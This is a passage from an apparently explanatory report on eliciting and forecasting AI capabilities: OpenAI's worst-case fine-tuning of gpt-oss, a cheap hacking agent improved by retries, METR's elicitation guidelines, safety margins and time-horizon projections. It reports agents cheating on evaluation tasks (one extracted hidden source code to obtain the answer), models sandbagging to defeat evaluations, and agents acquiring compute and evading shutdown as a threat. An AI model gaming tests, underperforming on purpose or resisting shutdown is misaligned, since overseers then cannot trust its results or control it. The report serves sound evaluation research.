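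Some evidence suggests that the margin in biology was small. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that performs about as well as o3 on several tests may therefore have been only a little below the threshold.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made a total of 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on faulty lab procedures, but it declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every evaluation because it expected little further gain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review, and it could recommend only things that OpenAI could do in 14 working days, a deadline that real attackers don't have.

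### What $36 can buy

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University (2025), studied the opposite case, an attacker with almost no money. The attacker had eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, at a total cost of less than $36. The attacker could not bring in a stronger model or human expertise, so any improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts and from learning whether each had succeeded.

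The agent combined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, with an existing scaffold for hacking challenges. The main tasks came from a competition for high school students. The researchers used 54 of them for practice and kept 36 for the test, on which the original agent succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt. They then studied five ways to improve it, which they call degrees of freedom:

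- **Repeated attempts.** The agent starts the task again until it succeeds. The budget covers up to 33 attempts.
- **More steps.** Each attempt may run for longer. Success on the first attempt stopped improving at 40 steps, and some agents simply repeated the same command.
- **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the model reads the record of what happened and adds advice to the prompt for the next attempt. The budget covers 15 rounds.
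- **Self-training.** The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs. Here there were only 33 of them, all from the practice tasks.
- **Workflow refinement.** The model rewrites part of its own scaffold, and the attacker keeps whichever version does best on the practice tasks.

The best method, prompt refinement, raised the share of tasks the agent solved from 58% to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The failure counts in the paper imply that most of this gain came from trying again. After ten attempts, the agent had solved about 81% of the tasks with prompt refinement and about 80% with plain repetition.

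Self-training took 7.1 of the eight hours, including practice runs and a final test. It improved the agent on tasks it had not seen, even with so few examples. But longer training made the agent's solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. For an attacker with $36, having the weights is therefore less useful for fine-tuning than for running the agent many times unmonitored.

Retrying, like a larger token budget, helps less against a live target. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt if, for example, a login page locks the account after a few wrong passwords. This rules out both repetition and prompt refinement. The attacker has to prepare the agent beforehand through self-training or a better workflow, and an eight-hour budget leaves little room for either.

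*The “Bubble” of Risk* (Wei et al.) describes the agents within an attacker's reach as a bubble around the model. An ordinary evaluation measures one agent inside it. The bubble grows with each way the attacker can improve the agent, and its size depends on how much computing power they can buy. A developer also enlarges it by offering a fine-tuning service or allowing repeated queries. Reachable capability is the score of the best agent in the bubble. The paper calls computing power an imperfect but convenient measure of the bubble's size. It leaves out skill and data, for instance.

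### A ceiling and a floor

The two studies seem to conflict. OpenAI's study assumed an adversary with at least 25,000 times as much money as the one in the Princeton study, yet it found almost no improvement at hacking.

| | OpenAI | Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined attacker | Experts with advanced training tools | Someone with no outside help |
| Computing budget | At least $1 million | Less than $36 |
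| Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Challenges tested | Professional level | High school level |
| Attempts allowed before improvement | 12 | 1 |
| Gain | Within the margin of error | More than 40% |

Much of the difference comes from the starting points. OpenAI's baseline included 12 attempts at each challenge, while Wei and colleagues began with one attempt and counted further attempts as part of the gain. The Princeton tasks were also easier. On two harder sets, the same agent solved only about 3% and 6% of challenges in one attempt, and raising its limit from 20 steps to 30 made almost no difference. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss heavily by reinforcement learning before anyone tried to improve it further, which left less for an attacker to add.

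The Princeton result is best read as a lower bound, because even an attacker with very little money and no expertise could improve this agent by at least that much on these tasks. A better-equipped attacker could add a web browser, correct the prompts by hand, use reinforcement learning or have the agent learn from a stronger model, all of which Wei and colleagues left out. They recommend that evaluators, at minimum, keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the scores level off, and show that the scores have done so.

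OpenAI had its own researchers play the attacker to estimate an upper limit on what outsiders could add by fine-tuning. They were probably more skilled than most attackers, and the budget they assumed was large compared with the cost of the original training. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $9.5 million at the price Wei and colleagues paid. A budget of a million dollars is more than a tenth of that, far above the 1% that Davidson and colleagues considered typical of fine-tuning.

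It is still only an estimate of the ceiling. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had done better with ones that divide the work among several agents. They also suspected that further training on a large body of specialist text might add knowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't. An outside group could spend a year improving any of these. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions also exclude the possibility that a biology company substantially retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and publishes the result. An attacker could start from those weights without needing the company's money.

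### Outside fine-tuning since then

In cybersecurity, outsiders often publish specialised models like this. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists many of them, including Foundation-Sec-8B, whose makers continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. On cybersecurity tasks, it reportedly matched the version of Llama with nearly nine times as many weights. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that, for a later version trained to reason, reinforcement learning raised scores by about 6 points on each of two tests of classifying software weaknesses. Defenders need this knowledge as much as attackers do, and the tests don't show whether the model is better at breaking into a network.

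Li, W and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Feyospace-v1*. Their seven-person independent team fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models, improving their results by an average of about 24% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 10% on capture-the-flag challenges. So the fact that OpenAI gained little from cyber fine-tuning in 2025 is no reason to expect the same of other models, or of teams with better data.

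These teams started from other models, so their results don't show whether anyone has exceeded OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss. A direct test would run outsiders' best fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss on the professional hacking challenges and biology tests that OpenAI used.

Such a test would be more informative now than in 2025, because builders have much better help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Someone fine-tuning gpt-oss today could use a far stronger model than o3 to write the training software or suggest experiments. Some of the resulting ability would come from the helper, as it did with Orca. The weights of gpt-oss, however, are the same as in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues had hoped that developers would find ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning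 of later releases, but *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that such defences wear away if the attacker keeps training.

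## Estimating capability within reach without building every agent

OpenAI could test gpt-oss as a well-equipped attacker would because it had its own training system and plenty of computing power. Most evaluators have a small team and a few weeks, so they can build only a few of the agents that an attacker could. In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Under these guidelines, evaluators make the easy improvements, read the runs that still fail, and judge which of those failures somebody else could easily fix.

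A developer could cheat by adjusting its model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is less likely to work if the evaluators are actively trying to improve the agent.

### The procedure

The evaluators begin by building a competent agent. They fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They also give it a command line, room to reason, and a way to keep track of long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever scores highest.

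They then work on a development set, a collection of practice tasks. After each round of runs, they look for the most important causes of failure and try to remove them with training, better prompts or changes to the scaffold. They can stop once they have removed all the trivial faults and dealt with every major cause of the remaining failures. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the top five is enough. METR hopes this limit lets a small, experienced team finish within a month.

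Next, the evaluators run the agent on a separate test set. An example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines recommends giving each task a token budget worth at least twice what it would cost to have a human do it. They read every run that scored below the maximum and record why. Beth Barnes of METR said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that the whole process is more like a protocol than a benchmark, which is usually just a dataset.

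A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the agent to its practice tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. METR recommends trying the procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and possibly on a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless its prompt contains a password. A good procedure should bring out the hidden ability without the password.

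Finally, the evaluators write a report declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. The first declaration means only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce such a gain within a week.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

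A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix for it that works on one set of tasks will work on almost any other. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them.

Evaluators may correct spurious failures even on the test set. They can fix the fault and run the task again, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Anyone who seriously wanted to use the agent would make the same fix, so a score that included these failures would reflect the evaluators' haste more than the model's capability. Counting the run as a success takes the least work but is also the least reliable option, because the agent might have failed later anyway, as it did in the 2023 phishing test after the researchers had replaced its refusals.

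A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. For example, the agent may misunderstand a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to correct such failures on the development set but not on the test set.

A trade-off is a failure with an easy fix that would cause problems in other runs. Suppose an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix this run but might ruin another in which the checking was necessary. METR lets evaluators either correct trade-offs as if they were spurious failures, or look for a reasonable fix on the development set and leave any failures that remain on the test set.

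The better choice probably depends on who is building the agent. A company selling a general assistant can't tune it to every customer's task. The criminals in the Heron example care only about hospital networks, so they can choose the settings that work there, even if those settings make the agent worse at everything else. They can therefore remove most trade-offs as easily as spurious failures.

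It isn't always obvious whether a failure is spurious or reflects a real limitation. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it consistently errs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious problem, while one that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others is bad at judging difficulty, which is a real limitation.

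### The same runs, three scores

Suppose evaluators run an agent once on each of 50 test tasks, and it completes 20. They read the other 30 runs and find eight spurious failures: five refusals, two cases of missing instructions, and one correct answer that the scoring program rejected. Another seven are trade-offs, and the remaining 15 are real failures.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Score |
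|---|---|---|
| Only the runs that succeeded | 20 | 40% |
| Spurious failures as well | 28 | 56% |
| Spurious failures and trade-offs | 35 | 70% |

If the evaluators fixed the eight spurious failures and reran those tasks, the agent might succeed at only six of them, which would make the middle score 52%.

Suppose the developer has promised to strengthen its security if the score reaches 60%. Whether it must do so depends on how the evaluators treat the seven trade-offs. It could also depend on how they classify two of the real failures, since calling those spurious would raise the middle score from 56% to 60%. Luck in the choice of tasks matters even more, because with 50 tasks the 95% margin of error on a score of 56% is about 14 points either way.

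In November 2025 METR published similar alternatives for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It had read many failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. It had also found 14 runs in which the agent cheated, which get no credit in the standard score.

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard score | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
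| With cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| With both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The highest figure is almost twice the standard one, though METR considered all of them far from dangerous. METR also warned that removing faulty tasks after reading only failed runs is heavily biased, because it misses faults that help the agent. Removing the same seven tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 28% too, so the correction barely changed how the two models compare.

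### Setting a safety margin

Under METR's protocol, the developer adjusts the measured score for further training, elicitation and time, then compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Even a carefully adjusted score covers only what people could do with the model fairly soon, so the safety margin has to cover later enhancements.

For time horizons, it is natural to express the margin as a factor. If T is the time horizon considered dangerous, the highest measured horizon at which the developer can safely go on without new protections is

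T / (g × 2^(t/d)).

Here g is the factor by which better elicitation could extend the horizon now, t is the time until the next evaluation, and d is the time in which horizons double. Suppose T is 40 hours, g is 1.5, and the next evaluation is six months away. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. The margin is then a factor of about 4.2, and the developer should act once it measures a horizon of 9.4 hours. If it tested every three months instead, it could wait until about 16 hours. The developer should also add to t the time it needs to put new protections in place.

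The doubling time has a large effect on the result. The original data from METR (2026), covering 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. With six months between tests, a developer still using this figure would wait until the time horizon reached about 15 hours, although the limit under the four-month trend is only 9.4 hours.

Both trends describe successive models, so they suit a developer that will keep training new ones. If the weights stay the same, progress can come only from enhancements and larger budgets, and evaluators have much less evidence about how fast that progress is.

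They also have little evidence about g. METR (2024) ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform safety margins, and found that its own work on the agent added 8 points, with a plausible range from zero to 16. To cover that whole range on a test with a danger threshold of 80%, a developer would have to act at 64%. But the range comes from a single model and mostly harmless tasks. Some of the 8 points may also have come from fixing spurious failures, and a developer that has already corrected those should not count the same gain again in its margin.

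Modest gains in success rate can mean a large gain in time horizon. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take humans. The first level covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level spans a fourfold range. The protocol adds up the agent's success rates across the levels to get L, then converts L into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. An improvement of 10 percentage points on each of five levels adds 0.5 to L, which doubles the time horizon.

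For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a worst-case time horizon six months ahead. It used bootstrap samples to find a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally, and took a value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded. This gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR thought most other ways of making the projection would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The projection assumed no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

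### Margins that are too small or too large

If the margin is too small, a model can become dangerous between two evaluations, and by the time the developer finds out, someone may have published or stolen the weights.

Ordinary measurement error can use up the whole margin. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 4.2 times the central estimate, so a margin of the same factor would leave nothing for later progress. Under METR's protocol, a developer that needs 95% confidence must repeat the tests until the whole interval falls below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. But repetition only reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. Much of the uncertainty about time horizons comes from the choice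 of tasks, and evaluators need more tasks to reduce it.

Too large a margin makes developers delay harmless models and pay for unnecessary protections, and it may lead them to ignore the warnings. In 2024, METR offered a one-hour horizon as a very conservative bound. For a model below that bound, even a further training run with four times the effective compute seemed unlikely to bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. By November 2025, METR called a model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes low-risk. The two horizons come from somewhat different calculations, but a developer that had treated one hour as a hard limit would have stopped well before METR saw any serious danger.

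METR had anticipated this and suggested that a developer reaching an early threshold should often pause and build better tests before adding expensive protections. It also recognized that a developer following this advice under pressure to release a model might write the new tests so that the model passes.

### Weaknesses of the guidelines

When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation under them or shown by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations ["somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only"]. Sorting failures is laborious, and METR points out that evaluators underestimate a model if they mistake an easily fixed failure for a real one, and overestimate it if they make the opposite mistake.

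A developer that wants to release its model has an interest in classifying failures as real rather than easy to fix. METR proposes letting a third party read the test runs and check that each remaining failure is explained and correctly classified. This would catch careless or dishonest classification, but not mistakes that arise because the reviewer and the evaluators share a wrong view of what is hard to fix.

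That kind of mistake is easy to make, because new methods sometimes remove failures that looked real. METR's guidelines list difficulty with logic, and with using information from earlier in a task, as real failures. Later the same year, OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o in science and mathematics, apparently because of post-training rather than better pretraining. An evaluator who had called GPT-4o's mistakes in logic real would have followed the guidelines correctly and still underestimated what OpenAI could soon do with a similar model. OpenAI's work went far beyond the moderate effort the guidelines are meant to cover, but anyone assessing what a developer's own staff could build has to allow for work on that scale.

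A model that deliberately underperformed could also defeat the method, because its failures might look real to everyone who read them.

### Has anyone tried to beat the score?

METR proposed two ways to check an evaluation afterwards. Another team could try to improve the agent's score substantially, or the evaluators could wait and compare their projections with later agents.

There seems to be no published case of an evaluator giving its model and tasks to a rival team for this purpose. Broadley's reproduction of the 2023 study came close and found a task that the original agents had wrongly seemed unable to do, but it predated the guidelines.

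Since then, the main challenge to METR's results has been about scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so its chart misses much of the recent progress. A reply to the post pointed out that METR had tested both. Besides the comparison using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR (2026) mentions earlier trials of Claude Code with two other Anthropic models, which brought no major improvement. Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffold when run with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks.

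These trials are good evidence that METR had not overlooked an easy gain from using a popular product, but weaker evidence of what a determined builder could achieve, since METR's own staff ran them and nobody spent weeks adapting a scaffold or fine-tuning the model. Token budgets have been a bigger source of error in some tests, such as AISI's hacking tasks, but METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own tasks.

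In a proper check, a second team would get the same model, the same development set and perhaps a month, but would not see the test set. The ratio between the two teams' time horizons would directly measure g. After ten or so trials with different models, developers could base their margins on the largest gaps the second teams found.

The other check, comparing a projection with later results, can be done only roughly for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, two months after the date of the worst-case projection, METR (2026) reported on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Using its standard method, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, below the projected 13 hours and 25 minutes. But METR had changed its task set since the projection, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate also depended on how METR treated the model's unusual amount of cheating.

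### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 guidelines deal mostly with agents that fail for trivial reasons and mention spurious successes only briefly, but spurious successes have since become a major problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 examine 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

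| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure may understate the model's capability, since the agent might have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval then reaches 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

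Evaluators now also depend more on what developers tell them. Before its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI questions about the model. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. This is close to the declaration that evaluators should make under the guidelines, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from a low score. METR did not verify the answers, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

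Token budgets have also grown, from 500,000 tokens per task in METR's GPT-4 experiment to 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because the newer setup used more tokens for each action. Outside reviewers have begun to look at elicitation too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether their elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) looks for a similar gap in academic papers, where slow publication and limited API access can make models seem weaker than they are. However, it overstates METR's evidence when it says METR showed that elicitation matters much more than model version. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, even OpenAI's post-training mattered only about as much as a change of model.

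METR had no reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research.

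## Forecasting the best agents of a planned model

A developer deciding whether to start a training run has no failed agent runs to read, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer needs to forecast both how capable the model will be when training ends and how much people will then add to that capability by a given date.

For time horizons, the two forecasts multiply:

H = H₀ × G × E

H₀ is the time horizon of the best agent today, G is the growth in horizons by the time the new model is ready, and E is the factor by which later enhancements extend the new model's horizon. Suppose H₀ is 10 hours, the new model will be ready in nine months, and a year of enhancement could give an E anywhere from 1.5 to 4. G is 2.4 if horizons double every seven months and 5.7 if they double every 3.6 months. Multiplying H₀, G and E gives the best agent a horizon between 37 and 226 hours. The top of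 that range is about six times the bottom, although the ranges for G and E each span less than a factor of three.

The ends of that range assume that both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. If each forecast is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 (2^√2) instead of four. But the errors probably do tend to go the same way, because better reinforcement learning methods improve new models and also help outsiders improve old ones, and a stronger model can write better scaffolds and training data for itself.

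A forecaster can also count the same gain twice. The best published scores already include the developer's post-training and a good scaffold, so a trend drawn through them includes past progress in both. E should cover only what people add after release.

Starting from the plain model instead creates the opposite problem. Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the forecast leaves out everything done to the model afterward, such as the reinforcement learning that helped make o1 stronger than GPT-4o.

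### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a method that needs only a model's release date. Its first step is a straight line that turns the date into a rating of general ability:

rating = c × date + d

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns those votes into a number for each model. The second step is an S-curve that turns the rating into a benchmark score:

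score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The researchers fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all the models they had, assuming that frontier models follow the same relationship between rating and score as the rest.

An S-curve suits benchmarks because no score can pass 100%. The same improvement in ability raises the score by different amounts at different points on the curve. An improvement that raises a score from 50% to 62% would raise a score of 95% only to 97%. A forecaster can therefore badly misjudge a model's ability near the top of the curve and still predict its score quite well.

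Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. They also tried starting from training compute, predicting scores directly without a rating, and replacing the Elo rating with a combined benchmark score, weighted to best separate the models. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points, a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

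| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The combined benchmark score performed best, but the researchers chose the Elo rating because almost every frontier model has one. They based their forecasts on dates because companies had mostly stopped publishing their training compute. A developer knows its own training compute, but these results give little reason to expect that using it would improve the forecast.

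An error of 9.5 points is encouraging for such a simple method, but the back-test was easier than the real task. Some of its forecasts covered periods of only two months. All six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning or following instructions without agents, so the back-test doesn't show how well anyone can forecast the effect of scaffolds.

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for each benchmark. The low-elicitation forecast used only their own results, and the high-elicitation forecast added scores from public leaderboards.

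| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | When high elicitation reaches 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

They also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. The 95% interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help plan a training run.

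### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, is a reasonable test case. It scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in a far more elaborate scaffold, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

The low-elicitation forecast can be compared most fairly with mini-SWE-agent, which is about as simple as the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used. The forecast was 23 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the back-test. Some of this error may come from the cap of 50 messages, which other evaluators need not have applied. The high-elicitation forecast was about 9 points too high compared with the elaborate scaffold. Another agent may have scored a few points higher by January, which would make that error smaller.

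The largest error was in the gap between the two forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues expected good elicitation to add 33 points, but the elaborate scaffold added less than one for Opus 4.5. They had measured a gap of 29 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in effect assumed that elicitation would help later models as much. But developers trained the later models to do much of what the scaffolds had done. The researchers had warned that reasoning models like o1 might make even their high forecast too low, but only the low forecast proved too low.

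The high forecast may also have been too high because the S-curve rises towards 100%. Scores level off below that on a benchmark with some broken tasks, as METR found in its own task set.

A fair test would compare the low Cybench forecast with the score of a simple scaffold given about 2 million tokens, and the high forecast with the score of the best public agent. The closest evidence on the low forecast is from AISI, which tests hacking in a simple scaffold with 2.5 million tokens, though on different tasks. AISI's estimate of progress since late 2024 nearly doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, so the 55% forecast was probably too low, by an unknown amount.

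The high Cybench forecast was only 11 points above the low one. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to how little effort anyone had yet made to raise Cybench scores. The gap therefore reflects the work builders had done by early 2025, and is a poor guide to what a criminal group could do if it spent a year on the problem.

Even a perfect forecast of SWE-bench scores would need careful interpretation because, according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. METR adds that agents might get more fixes accepted with more elicitation or human feedback, so the finding doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do.

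### Forecasting the enhancements

Pimpale and colleagues forecast how capable new models will be, each with the scaffolds of its time. A developer that publishes a model's weights also needs to know how much that model will improve as people find new ways to use it. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk.

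They started from the enhancements in the review by Davidson and colleagues, added others, and gave each a date and a compute-equivalent gain. They counted only methods that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and make each use at most 100 times as expensive. Since most methods help with only some tasks, they scaled the gains down to fit a hypothetical average task. For example, they estimated a gain of about 20 on answering questions for WebGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser. They judged that this gain applies to two of the five most important kinds of task, so they counted it as 8.

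Lifland and colleagues then had to allow for overlap. RETRO, a model that looks up similar text while it writes, had a gain of 2 on its own but does much the same job as WebGPT. They therefore raised its gain to the power of 0.2 before multiplying, which gives 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Adding Toolformer in the same way brought the total for tools to 16. By October 2023, the totals for the other types were 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for choosing among answers and 169 for fine-tuning data.

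To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the last:

total gain = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

With the October 2023 totals, this comes to about 45,000. Multiplying the five totals without exponents would give more than 860 million, so the result depends heavily on the exponents, which allow for overlap.

A line through the totals over time rises by a factor of about ten a year. Lifland and colleagues also tried other values for the constant 0.6, which they call arbitrary:

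| Constant | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 40 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 1,600 times |

They consider all four values defensible and ask readers not to take the central estimate too seriously. They describe many of the inputs as quick educated guesses. The arithmetic also seems to have a gap. The running total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134 at an entry that, by their own figures, should add nothing. Without that rise, the overall total would fall from about 45,000 to about 19,000.

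They had almost no data on how enhancements combine. One of the few cases they found was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps. There, the search program LATS alone was worth about 400 times the compute and ReAct about 4 times, while the two together were worth about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. This surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

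The estimate could also be too high, because newer enhancements use more computing power and some of the trend therefore reflects higher spending. It could be too low, because the list leaves out methods that nobody had measured in a suitable way. Lifland and colleagues guess that these errors roughly cancel. They also expect diminishing returns on a fixed model, since no scaffold would make GPT-2 program as well as GPT-4, and they cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. If stronger models generally gain less, E depends on G, and a developer can't forecast the two separately and multiply them.

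A factor of ten a year is probably too high for outsiders working on a current model. The list includes training a model to follow instructions and prompting it to reason step by step, both of which developers now build in before release. METR gained only 8 points on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already post-trained, and that could have been luck. Lifland and colleagues recommend replacing compute-equivalent gain with direct tests of combinations of enhancements on a fixed model, using benchmarks for dangerous abilities. Such tests would be the best source for E.

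### A forecast behind a finding of low risk

The projection in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was part of an argument about models OpenAI had yet to build. METR was assessing two dangers that can arise before a company releases a model: AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold, or an agent might acquire computing power, maintain it and avoid shutdown. METR therefore looked six months ahead and asked whether any model on the existing trend could do either.

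METR estimates that an expert would need more than 20 hours to rebuild a Flash video game by playing it. An agent at METR's worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes would probably fail at tasks like this more than half the time. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would also fail more than a fifth of the time at some day-long tasks.

METR argued that such an agent could not speed up research tenfold. If people must review the agent's code, and reviewing it takes more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it, the speed-up stays below tenfold however fast the agent writes. An agent copying itself across the internet would need to be far more reliable still, because people would be trying to find it and shut it down. METR also expected agents to do worse in practice than on its tasks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had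 made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

METR concluded that the risk was low if the trend held, but said that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing. OpenAI had given it confidential information about these assumptions. The overall probability of danger is

P(danger) = P(trend holds) × P(danger if it holds) + P(break) × P(danger if it breaks).

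METR's argument covers the risk if the trend holds. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of danger if the trend holds, a 10% chance that it breaks, and a 5% chance of danger if it does. The possibility of a break then adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, about five times as much as the possibility that the trend holds. A developer that quotes only "low risk" from such a report leaves out what may be the larger part of the risk.

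The projection also had no separate term for enhancement. It extended a trend across OpenAI's models, each measured in METR's own scaffolds, and relied on OpenAI's assurances about elicitation. This method is better suited to a short-term forecast about a company's own unreleased models than to a forecast for stolen weights two years later.

METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol later fell within this bound, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached it months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This result doesn't make METR's bound wrong, because the bound applied only to OpenAI. But an assessor who applied it to the whole industry would have had two months less time than expected.

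METR had also worked out how long a horizon its tasks could measure. A hypothetical agent that did as well on every task as the best agent tested so far would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The projected 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore close to the limit of what METR knew it could measure, which would make the forecast hard to check.

### Doubling times that keep getting shorter

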